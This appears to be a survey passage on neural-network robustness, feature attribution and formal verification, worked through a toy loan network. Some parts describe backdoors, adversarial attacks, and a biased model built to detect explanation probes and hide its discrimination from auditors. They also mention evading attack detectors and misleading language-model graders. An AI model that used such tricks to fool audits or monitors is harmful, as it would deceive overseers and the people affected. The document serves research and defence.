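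Adversarial training adds this request. During training, a program repeatedly creates adversarial examples against the network's current weights and gives them the labels of the original images. Goodfellow and colleagues combined the two kinds of example in a single loss:

new loss = ½ · J(θ, x, y) + ½ · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

The second term is a partial specification that amounts to "keep the same label when every pixel moves by ε in the worst direction". On handwritten digits, it cut the error rate under attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Adding random noise to the training images instead left the error rate at 86 per cent or higher. The improvement didn't require interpreting any hidden units, which suggests that lacking a specification matters more here than lacking an interpretation.

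But distance is a crude substitute for knowing which changes matter. Moving a whole digit one pixel to the left changes many pixel values but leaves the digit the same. *Towards White Box Deep Learning* (Satkiewicz, 2024) instead builds some of this knowledge into a small network that tells 3s from 5s. The first layer sorts each pixel into roughly "on", "off" or "undecided", which discards most small changes in brightness. A later layer detects fragments of lines even when they are shifted, turned or stretched a little. People can see what each layer does, and the network was right about 92 per cent of the time under a strong attack, without adversarial training.

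This network is both readable and robust, but that does not necessarily support the critics, because Satkiewicz chose its parts specifically to ignore changes that should not matter. He also reports that a model can be interpretable without being robust. His result fits the view that knowledge of irrelevant changes provides the protection, and that this knowledge can be easier to build in when the parts have a meaning.

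If the bank used adversarial training on its loan network, it would be setting a lending policy that small differences in income or debt never matter.

### Features without names and hidden tampering

If people could name the features that attackers exploit, they could decide which ones a network should be allowed to use. A loan officer who saw that approval depended on the final digit of an applicant's phone number would stop the network from using that digit. But people have no names for the faint patterns in CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues add that an explanation that omits these patterns to be readable will not be faithful, because the network uses them.

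Naming every feature would not be enough to stop these attacks, though. Every entry on the 1,000-item scorecard has a name, but the attack changes all of them a little, so there is no single bad entry to remove. A network can also sometimes be made more robust without naming its features. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to keep only what an adversarially trained network responded to. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was substantially more robust, although nobody had identified the features that were removed.

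Opacity matters more when someone has tampered with the network. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), written at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes a network that reads a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit of 100. This is a backdoor, like those in Corallo and colleagues' experiments, and no line in the network's weights spells out what the sticky note does. But anyone reading the bank's three rules would notice an extra rule that approved everyone called Smith.

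Berghoff and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of interpreting networks makes their vulnerability worse, which is a weaker claim than saying it causes the vulnerability. Inspecting a network can also reveal effects of an attack without a full interpretation. Gorton and Lewis found that strongly attacked images activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary ones near the end of an image network. They did not test this as a way to detect attacks, and an attacker who knew about such a check might be able to avoid it.

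### Readable gradients

Image classifiers' gradients appear to link robustness with interpretability more directly. A gradient has a value for every pixel, so researchers can display it as a picture. The picture usually looks like noise for ordinary networks, but it tends to look meaningful for adversarially trained ones, and changing an image along their gradients often adds visible parts of the object. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed that adversarial training made a digit-recognition network's weights easier to interpret.

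Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple case. To illustrate, suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs using two measurements. On the first, cats average 1 and dogs −1, each with a variance of 1. On the second, cats average 0.1 and dogs −0.1, each with a variance of 0.01. The measurements are equally informative, because the difference between the averages and the standard deviation are both ten times smaller on the second. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average for cats divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. Its gradient therefore points mostly along the second measurement, where cats and dogs hardly differ in absolute terms.

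Adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if both measurements were noisier. If the variances become 2.6 and 1.1, the weights are about 0.38 and 0.09, and the gradient points mostly along the first measurement, which clearly differs between cats and dogs.

In this example, the gradient becomes readable because the classifier is robust. The critics' argument depends on the reverse, that making a network readable would make it robust. Satkiewicz mentions some evidence that readable gradients bring a degree of robustness, but his own model is readable and not robust, which counts against this being true in general.

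A readable gradient also shows only which small changes to the input would affect the output. For Ana, the gradient of the loan network's score is 2 for income and −1 for debt. These numbers are easy to understand, but they don't show what h1 stands for. Elimadi likewise leaves open whether reducing superposition in real networks would make them meaningfully easier to interpret.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

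Adversarial training is still the most widely studied defence for image classifiers, but it is far from complete. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, attacks each network with a standard set of four methods called AutoAttack. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still labels correctly under these attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the leaderboard's results and compares them with the accuracy of unprotected networks. The table gives its figures for three sets of photographs. In each case, the attacker may change every colour value by up to the stated fraction of its range.

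| Photographs | Allowed change | Defended networks | Average accuracy, no attack | Average robust accuracy | Best unprotected network, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network was right 93.6 per cent of the time without an attack and 75.3 per cent of the time with one. An ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues tested scored 94.8 per cent without an attack and 0 per cent with one. Defences have therefore achieved a great deal, but the best of them still fails on about one in four attacked small photographs.

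Some of the gap in ordinary accuracy between defended and unprotected networks comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared networks of the same or a similar design, the defence lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Both feature-based explanations predict such a drop. If faint patterns are useful, a network that ignores them loses information, and if superposition lets a network store more features, reducing superposition leaves room for fewer. But in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training slightly improved ordinary accuracy on handwritten digits.

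These scores are also upper limits, because a stronger attack may succeed where AutoAttack failed, and only a proof could rule that out. They cover only small changes to pixel values, so they are of little use for predicting the effect of sticky notes on road signs. Berghoff and colleagues found that attackers who adapt to a defence may get around any single published method, and they recommend combining several defences, including ordinary security measures outside the network.

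Robust accuracy is harder even to define for language models, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a small edit can change the right answer. Salvatore and colleagues expect language models to have the same underlying problem as image classifiers. For any given next word, they expect vast numbers of meaningless word sequences to make the model predict it confidently. They cite research in which such sequences misled language models grading written work.

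## Do feature-importance explanations show what the network did?

Many researchers score a network's inputs instead of asking what its hidden units mean. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number that is meant to show how much it contributed to an output. A bank can include these scores when it refuses a loan, and a doctor can view them as a coloured map over a scan.

### How the methods compute their scores

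The loan network gave the applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.8 a score of −0.7 and rejected her application. Three popular methods each produce a different explanation of this decision.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. It generates nearby inputs z, runs the network f on each of them, and finds the simple model g, usually a weighted sum, that minimises:

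Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here π(z) gives more weight to inputs close to the original, and Ω(g) penalizes g for using many features. The weights in g are the explanation. For photographs, LIME hides patches instead of changing numbers, and for text it removes words.

Close to the refused applicant, the network's score is exactly 5·income − 4·debt − 0.5. With a small neighbourhood and no penalty, LIME therefore gives income a weight of 5 and debt a weight of −4. For Ana, whose debt is just below her income, the weights depend on the width of the neighbourhood, which the user chooses. A small neighbourhood gives 2 and −1. A wider one includes people whose debt exceeds their income, which moves the weights towards 5 and −4.

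SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. The features are the players. If there are n features, the score of feature i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value v(S) is the network's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the others vary. The part in square brackets is a weight. The formula is equivalent to adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in v from adding feature i.

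To keep the arithmetic short, let the other features take the values of a single reference applicant with income 0.5 and debt 0.5, whose score is exactly 0. We need four scores:

- reference income and reference debt: 0
- her income and reference debt: 0.2
- reference income and her debt: −1.2
- her income and her debt: −0.7

If we add her income first, the score rises by 0.2. If we add it after her debt, the score rises by 0.5, from −1.2 to −0.7. The Shapley value of her income is the average of these two changes, 0.35. Adding her debt lowers the score by 1.2 if it comes first and by 0.9 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −1.05. The two values add up to −0.7, the difference between her score and the reference applicant's. With 30 features there are more than a billion sets of features, so the SHAP software usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

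Integrated gradients, another method from 2017, moves in a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x and adds up the gradient along the way:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t·(x − x′)) dt

On the line from the same reference applicant, debt exceeds income at every point after the start, so the gradient is 5 for income and −4 for debt. Income gets 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and debt gets 0.3 × −4 = −1.2. These also add up to −0.7.

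Grad-CAM is for image networks, in which a late layer produces a set of coarse grids, each recording where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to the grid's values. It then adds the weighted grids together, sets negative totals to 0, and stretches the result over the picture as a heat map. Grad-CAM uses hidden activations, but its map doesn't show what any of the patterns are.

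The arithmetic above is correct, but LIME's weights suggest that income mattered more to the refusal, while SHAP and integrated gradients both rank debt first. LIME measures how fast the score changes near the applicant, whereas the other two divide the difference between her score and another person's among the features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and found such conflicts on tables, text and images. They also interviewed 25 data scientists, who tended to settle disagreements by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

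LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients also cannot show how a network used its inputs, whatever settings are chosen. Their scores depend only on the function from inputs to outputs, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways get the same scores. At most, the scores can show which inputs mattered.

### Randomising the weights

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's weights with random ones, all at once, one layer at a time, or cumulatively from the output layer backwards, and compared the new heat maps with the originals. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so there was nothing sensible to learn.

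Some popular methods failed to show what the network did, because their maps hardly depended on its weights or training data. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, names guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, and guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. Their maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which an edge detector can do without any training.

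Later work supported part of this result and limited another. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradient unmodified do react when the network's weights are randomized. For integrated gradients on a large image network, randomizing the last layer brought the correlation between the old and new pixel rankings close to zero.

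*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome also depends on the task. If each picture contains a single object, a map that outlines the object looks right whatever the network learned. The paper used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed on this task, because its maps highlighted whichever object determined the label. So its failure in the original test does not prove that its maps are unrelated to what the network learned in every setting.

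Researchers still use the test to vet new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed greatly when the weights were randomized, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also produce a different map for different weights.

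### Hiding a bias

The tests so far assume nobody is trying to deceive the person reading the explanation. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) considered the case where someone is. LIME and SHAP both run the model on invented inputs, many of them unlike any real person. For example, they might give a lender's model the data for a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years in the same job.

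Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell invented inputs from real ones and built it into a biased model. The model decided by race or gender alone on real inputs, but used a harmless feature when the detector judged an input to be invented. They tested it on data about criminal defendants, neighbourhood crime and German borrowers. The explanations often ranked the harmless feature first, although the model had not used it for any real decision. The attack worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

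A bank's customers or a regulator therefore can't rely on such scores alone if the bank has a motive to hide something. An auditor could still detect this model's discrimination by comparing its decisions on real applicants of different races.

### What the scores cannot settle

Suppose two banks score applicants by income alone. At the first, the score equals the income. At the second, the score is twice the income until income reaches 0.4, and then falls by as much as income rises. An applicant with no income scores 0 at both banks. An applicant with income 0.6 scores 0.6 at both, because the second bank's score rises to 0.8 and then falls by 0.2.

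SHAP and integrated gradients both give her income a score of 0.6 at each bank when the baseline is an income of 0. They must, because attributions have to add up to the difference between the model's output for her and its output at the baseline, and income is the only feature. But a small pay rise would help her at the first bank and hurt her at the second, so anyone who predicts its effect from the attribution will make the same prediction for both banks and be wrong about one.

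Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods whose scores add up in this way and whose scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of the scores for each model. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The proof works by changing the model on inputs far from the applicant's, which alters her scores but not the model's behaviour near her.

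The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions mislead people about most networks. But it means a user needs some further reason to trust an attribution on a particular question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and running the model again to answer it. If the refused applicant wants to know whether slightly more income would help, the bank can enter 0.61 instead of 0.6 and see that her score rises from −0.7 to −0.65.

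Features that carry nearly the same information cause a different difficulty. Suppose the bank has an applicant's income from both her application form and her tax return. It trains two networks that are equally accurate, but one happens to rely on the form and the other on the tax return. We might want a ranking of the features to have these properties:

- It is faithful, so it puts first whichever feature the network relies on more.
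- It is stable, so it is the same for both networks.
- It is complete, so it always places one of the two features above the other.

No ranking can be faithful, complete and stable, because a faithful and complete ranking must differ between the two networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves this for any type of model and includes a version checked in the proof language Lean. The size of the effect varies by method. The lasso, a kind of regression that drops redundant features, can give all the weight to one source of income and none to the other. Training many networks and averaging their importance scores makes the ranking stable, but the two sources of income then score about equally, so the ranking no longer places one above the other. It also no longer describes the one network that made the decision.

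*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a similar result. It shows that scoring each feature separately can fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring the group as a whole. For the bank, that would mean one score for income, wherever the figure came from.

### The dispute over Shapley values

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang object even to exact Shapley values. One example in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) is a function of two yes-or-no features with the outputs 0, 4, 3 and 3. We can read it as a bank's rule for credit limits. Students get £3,000, whether or not they have a job. Other customers get £4,000 if they have a job and nothing if they don't.

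Maya is a student with a job, so her limit is £3,000. If all four kinds of customer are equally common, the averages that SHAP needs are:

- knowing nothing about her: £2,500
- knowing only that she is a student: £3,000
- knowing only that she has a job: £3,500
- knowing both: £3,000

Learning first that she is a student raises the average by £500, and learning it second lowers the average by £500, so being a student scores 0. Learning first that she has a job raises the average by £1,000, and learning it second changes nothing, so having a job scores £500.

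But Maya's job has no effect on her limit, which would still be £3,000 if she lost it. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature irrelevant to a decision if it appears in no minimal set of features that is enough to guarantee the decision (an abductive explanation). Being a student is enough to guarantee Maya's limit, so her job is irrelevant, yet it gets the highest score. They also prove that an attacker who changes a decision by altering as few features as possible never needs to alter an irrelevant one. To change Maya's limit, an attacker would have to alter her student status.

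The score of exactly 0 depends on the mix of customers. If three quarters of them had jobs, being a student would score −£250 and having a job would score £250. Her job would still get a positive score, even though it did not affect her limit.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, measured how common such cases are by checking all 65,534 functions of four yes-or-no features, excluding the two that always give the same answer. In 61.7 per cent of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one decision. This happened in about a tenth of all decisions. An irrelevant feature had the highest score for at least one decision in 1.9 per cent of the functions, and in fewer than two in a thousand decisions overall. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that misleading functions also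 exist for larger numbers of features, but not that networks trained on real data tend to resemble them.

The obvious defence is that Shapley values measure something different. Maya's limit is £500 above the average, and SHAP divides that £500 among the facts about her. Her student status scores 0 in this division because two real effects cancel out. Early advocates of the method promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would score 0. That is still true of a feature that never affects anybody's output, but having a job does affect other people's limits.

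This defence is mathematically sound. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipated it and replied that people will still read a high score as a sign that the feature mattered to this decision. That seems right for Maya, who would probably conclude from her scores that she must keep her job to keep her limit. The scores would be less likely to mislead an analyst studying how the bank's customers differ from the average.

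Other defenders of SHAP point to its record. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) quote one who cites its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its use in leading scientific journals. They answer that popularity does not prove rigour, and want researchers to reassess the most important conclusions that rest on SHAP.

### Corrected scores

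*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the problem entirely to v(S), the average output. We can keep Shapley's formula if we replace that average. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) describes one replacement, the probability that the output stays the same when only the features in S are fixed. For Maya, that probability is 0.5 if we fix nothing or only her job, and 1 if we fix her student status. Her student status then scores 0.5 and her job scores 0.

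Létoffé and colleagues prefer a stricter version, in which v(S) is 1 if the features in S settle the decision and 0 otherwise. Maya's student status scores 1 and her job scores 0. They prove that under this definition a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

The correction loses information that the original scores had. The network refused the applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.8, but neither value alone guarantees refusal, because the network would approve some people with the same debt and others with the same income. Each feature therefore scores a half. These scores are correct, but they don't show that her debt counted against her and her income counted in her favour.

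The corrected scores are also hard to compute for complex models, because checking whether a set of features determines the decision may take too long. In those cases, the team's software, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of inputs, so a feature that looks irrelevant in the sample might matter for other inputs.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using an overlap score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top few features. The average overlap ranged from 0 on handwritten digits to 0.84 on measurements of iris flowers. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is accurate for the digits but not for the flowers. A low overlap counts as an error in SHAP only for users who want to know what determined the decision.

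Some of the gap may come from approximation. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares the SHAP software's feature rankings with rankings based on exact Shapley values, using models simple enough to calculate those values. The two rankings almost never matched. A user of the software may therefore get a poor estimate of a number that, even if exact, would not measure what she wants to know.

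### Finding a false cue

Engineers often use attributions to check whether a network relies on something it shouldn't. The best-known case, from 2019, involved a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image model that works from statistics about small patches of a picture and is not a neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied how it recognised horses in photographs using layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the quantities that contributed to it, working back through the calculation one stage at a time to the pixels. The map highlighted a photographer's watermark in the corner of the picture. Many of the horse photographs in the training data carried this mark, and the classifier had learned to use it. When the researchers pasted the mark onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse. For a deep neural network doing the same task, the map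 highlighted the horse and rider instead.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether such a map detects what a neural network has learned. They trained networks on different versions of a set of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In one version, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a useful clue. In another, half of each had it, so it was useless, and a third version had no watermarks. They then applied five attribution methods to the networks, including integrated gradients, a form of SHAP and two forms of relevance propagation.

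The networks trained with the useful watermark relied on it. They gave a randomly chosen dog a higher dog score than a randomly chosen cat 92 per cent of the time on photographs like those used in training, but only 79 per cent when the mark was equally common on both animals. The networks trained with the useless watermark showed no such drop.

The attributions barely reflected this difference. When the watermark was present, pixels in its area got about twice the average importance, regardless of how the network had been trained. Depending on the method, the mark's presence explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the area's importance, while whether it had been useful in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent.

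High scores for the watermark are not necessarily wrong in networks trained on images without watermarks, since an unfamiliar bright shape can disturb a network. These networks did somewhat worse when the mark was more common on dogs. The comparison between useful and useless marks is stronger evidence against the scores, because an engineer looking for a false cue must be able to use them to tell the two apart.

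Clark and colleagues then reversed the coding of colours, so that 0 meant the brightest value instead of the darkest. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before. But the form of SHAP and one form of relevance propagation now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Coding can affect the scores from integrated gradients, for example, because the formula multiplies each gradient by the distance from the reference value. If the reference is 0, a pixel with the value 0 always scores 0.

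These experiments cover simple two-way classification with one kind of network per task, and other methods or settings may do better. The horse result still holds, because pasting the watermark onto a car changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues got the idea for that test from a heat map. Clark and colleagues could find the same kind of fault without a map, by changing how often the watermark appeared, but they already knew about the watermark. An engineer who doesn't know what to look for may still spot a suspicious feature in a heat map, and can then remove that feature and run the network again.

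## What can be proved about a network's decision?

Running a network on an altered input shows what it does with that one input, while verification proves that the network meets a specification for every input in a stated region, even if the region contains infinitely many inputs. Verification tools can also find explanations with a guarantee, which LIME and SHAP scores lack.

### Bounding each layer

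Ana's income of 0.6 and debt of 0.5 gave her a score of 0.2 on the loan network, so the bank approved her. Suppose it wants to know whether small errors on her application form could have affected the decision. If each figure may be wrong by up to 0.05, her true income is between 0.55 and 0.65 and her true debt is between 0.45 and 0.55. The bank can't test every combination, but it can work out limits on each quantity in turn:

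- 2·x1 − x2 lies between 1.1 − 0.55 = 0.55 and 1.3 − 0.45 = 0.85, and so does h1.
- x2 − x1 is at most 0.55 − 0.55 = 0, so h2 is always 0.
- y therefore lies between 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05 and 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35.

The lowest possible score is above 0, so the network approves Ana whatever the errors were. This certifies that the network is robust at her input to changes of up to 0.05.

If the figures may be wrong by up to 0.12, h1 can be as low as 0.34 and h2 as high as 0.14. The lower limit on y is then 0.34 − 0.42 − 0.5 = −0.58. Someone with income 0.48 and debt 0.62 gets exactly this score. This input is a counterexample, so no certificate is possible. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the term "maximal safe radius" for the largest change that cannot alter a decision. For Ana, it is just under 0.056.

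Limits calculated this way are often too wide. Bollig's interview network is meant to reject candidates whose larger score is below 5, and it does so if its output is below 5:

- z1 = ReLU(0.33·x1 + 0.20·x2)
- z2 = ReLU(−0.1·x1 + 1.13·x2)
- z3 = ReLU(1.03·x1 − 1.03·x2)
- y = 0.24·z1 + 0.84·z2 + 0.97·z3 + 0.07

Suppose we want to prove that the network rejects everyone whose scores are both between 3 and 4.5. The upper limits on the three units are 2.385, 4.785 and 1.545, but these only show that y is at most 6.16. No candidate could reach that value, because x1 would have to be 4.5 to maximise z3 and, at the same time, 3 to maximise z2.

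Most modern tools reduce this problem by carrying formulas in x1 and x2 through the network instead of single numbers. In our region z1 and z2 are always positive, so their formulas are exact. The quantity inside z3 can have either sign, and for such a unit the tool replaces ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. If the quantity p lies between l and u, the line is:

ReLU(p) ≤ u·(p − l) / (u − l)

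Here l is −1.545 and u is 1.545, so z3 is at most 0.5·p + 0.7725. Substituting this gives y ≤ 0.495·x1 + 0.498·x2 + 0.819, which is at most 5.29. This limit is lower than 6.16 but still above 5, so the tool has to return "unknown".

Kwiatkowska and Zhang call a method sound if every property it reports as proved holds, and complete if it never answers "unknown". Bounding with straight lines is sound but incomplete.

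### Exact methods and their cost

To settle the question about the interview network, a tool can treat the two possible states of z3 separately:

- If x1 is at most x2, z3 is 0 and y = 0.997·x2 − 0.005·x1 + 0.07.
- If x1 is greater than x2, y = 0.994·x1 − 0.002·x2 + 0.07.

Both are below 4.55 throughout the region, so the network rejects all these candidates. In this strategy, called branch and bound, the tool calculates limits, splits a case in two if they are inconclusive, and repeats. The strategy is complete for ReLU networks given enough time, because once the tool has settled the state of every unit, only linear formulas remain.

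Each undecided unit can double the number of cases. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) note in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* that verification is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check once found, but every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

Researchers compare verification tools at VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes an edition with 25 sets of problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for running out of time, and −150 for a wrong answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that violates the property.

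The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds, calculated on graphics processors, with branch and bound. The α in its name is the adjustable slope of the line below each undecided ReLU, which the tool tunes to tighten the final limits. The networks in the competition range from aircraft collision-avoidance systems with 300 hidden units each to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Tools can sometimes answer questions about a network that large if the questions allow little change to the input, but that doesn't mean they could certify everything its owner might want to know.

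### Adding noise

Randomised smoothing can certify larger networks because it never looks inside them. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the method its standard form in 2019. It replaces the network with a new classifier that adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common decision. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the copies (more than half) gets the same decision, that decision cannot change within a straight-line distance of:

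R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

A share p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.05, the loan network approves about 94 per cent of Ana's noisy copies. Since Φ⁻¹(0.94) is about 1.55, the smoothed classifier approves everyone within 0.05 × 1.55, or just under 0.08, of her.

Cohen and colleagues applied this to ImageNet, where their classifier was both correct and certified on 49 per cent of test images for changes of up to 0.5 in straight-line distance. But the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so the original network may still change its decision. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because p is estimated from a sample. Kaulen and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in NNV, one of the competing tools, whose sampling-based mode handles larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

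### No classifier is robust everywhere

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove that no classifier with real-valued inputs can be robust at every point unless it always gives the same answer. This is because the decision must change somewhere on a straight line from an approved applicant to a refused one, and near that point an arbitrarily small step can change it. For example, the loan network gives an applicant with income 0.5 and debt 0.49 a score of 0.01. If her income falls by 0.004 and her debt rises by 0.004, the network refuses her.

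They conclude that attempts to certify robustness are futile, and that competitions mislead because they test only a sample of points. This objection is fair against anyone who infers from a few hundred certified images that a network is robust in general. But it doesn't apply to Ana's certificate, which covers only changes of up to 0.05 from her figures. A bank could calculate a certificate for each applicant when she applies, and send the applications it can't certify to a loan officer.

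### Explanations with a guarantee

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation answers "Why?" with a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take in the allowed region. A contrastive explanation answers "Why not something else?" with a minimal set of features for which changing their values can change the decision. A set is minimal if it stops working when any one feature is removed.

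Marques-Silva complains that explanations without guarantees can fit opposite decisions. For example, "Her debt is below her income" is true of Ana, but also of the refused applicant with income 0.2 and debt 0.1.

Suppose Ana's figures may change by up to 0.12. If we fix her income at 0.6, her debt can rise to at most 0.62, which gives a score of 0.58 − 0.06 − 0.5 = 0.02. The network still approves her, so her income alone is an abductive explanation. Fixing only her debt is not enough, because an income of 0.48 then gives a score of −0.1. Since changing her income alone can reverse the decision, her income is also a contrastive explanation.

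Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, introduced this restriction to a distance. The answer can depend heavily on which distance we choose:

| Allowed change | Abductive explanation | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | nothing needs to be fixed | none |
| 0.12 | income | income |
| 0.13 | income and debt together | income; debt |

At 0.13, Ana's debt can reach 0.63, which brings her score to −0.02 even if her income stays the same. The bank could truthfully tell her that her income alone determined the decision, or that both her income and her debt were needed, depending on a choice of 0.12 or 0.13 that has nothing to do with lending.

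### How the two kinds fit together

A hypothetical bank approves a loan if the applicant has a job (a) and either savings (b) or a guarantor (c). Farid has all three. His job and savings are enough for approval, as are his job and guarantor, so the abductive explanations are {a, b} and {a, c}. He would be refused if he lost his job, or if he lost both his savings and his guarantor, so the contrastive explanations are {a} and {b, c}.

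Each abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive ones, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each of them, but no longer does if we remove any of its features. Each contrastive explanation is also a minimal hitting set of the abductive ones, so anyone who has all the explanations of one kind can work out all those of the other.

An abductive explanation must share a feature with {b, c}. Otherwise savings and guarantor would both be free to change, and losing both would change the decision, which an abductive explanation rules out. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the duality still holds when changes are limited to a set distance. The duality is useful in practice because, according to Bassan and colleagues, finding contrastive explanations and calculating their hitting sets is often faster than looking for the smallest abductive explanation directly.

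A contrastive explanation shows only that some change to the listed features would change the decision. Income is a contrastive explanation for Ana because some change to her income would lead to a refusal, but a rise would not. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, define a stronger kind, which gives the new values, specifies which other features must stay the same, and guarantees a different decision whatever happens to the rest. If Farid's bank refused someone with a job but no savings or guarantor, it could tell her that she would be approved if she acquired savings and kept her job, with or without a guarantor. This is much more useful for planning what to do next than a list of features that might matter.

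### From adversarial examples to explanations

An adversarial example within the allowed region changes the decision by changing some set of features. That set must contain a contrastive explanation, so every abductive explanation must include at least one of the changed features. If no adversarial example exists in that region, no feature needs to be fixed, as for Ana at 0.05.

Huang and Marques-Silva use this connection to turn any suitable robustness tool into an explanation tool. Their basic algorithm fixes every feature, then frees them one at a time. After each step, it uses the tool to check whether changing only the free features can produce an adversarial example. If so, it fixes the latest feature again; otherwise it leaves that feature free.

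For Ana at 0.12, the algorithm might free her debt first. No adversarial example exists, so her debt stays free. When it also frees her income, the tool finds the counterexample with income 0.48 and debt 0.62, so the algorithm fixes her income again. After two queries to the tool, the result is her income alone.

The order in which the algorithm frees inputs can affect the result. Freeing Farid's savings first leads to {a, c}, while freeing his guarantor first leads to {a, b}. The results can also differ in size. In a toy network that Bassan and colleagues describe, the first two of three inputs form a minimal explanation, but so does the third on its own. The algorithm guarantees a minimal explanation, but not necessarily the smallest one.

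The number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of features, but each one is a verification problem that may be very hard. Huang and Marques-Silva report that earlier methods could explain only networks with a few tens of ReLU units.

### FAME and a residual network

VERIX+, the leading exact method for networks, saves time by freeing features in groups and checking each group with an exact verifier. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of these checks with straight-line bounds, which are faster but looser.

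Features that are each harmless to free alone may change the decision when freed together. Farid would still be approved without his savings, or without his guarantor, but not without both. FAME accounts for this by adding up the features' worst-case effects. For each wrong class, it calculates the most that each feature could contribute to that class, and a limit on the total contribution, beyond which the class could overtake the correct one. It can safely free a group of features if their total stays within the limit for every wrong class.

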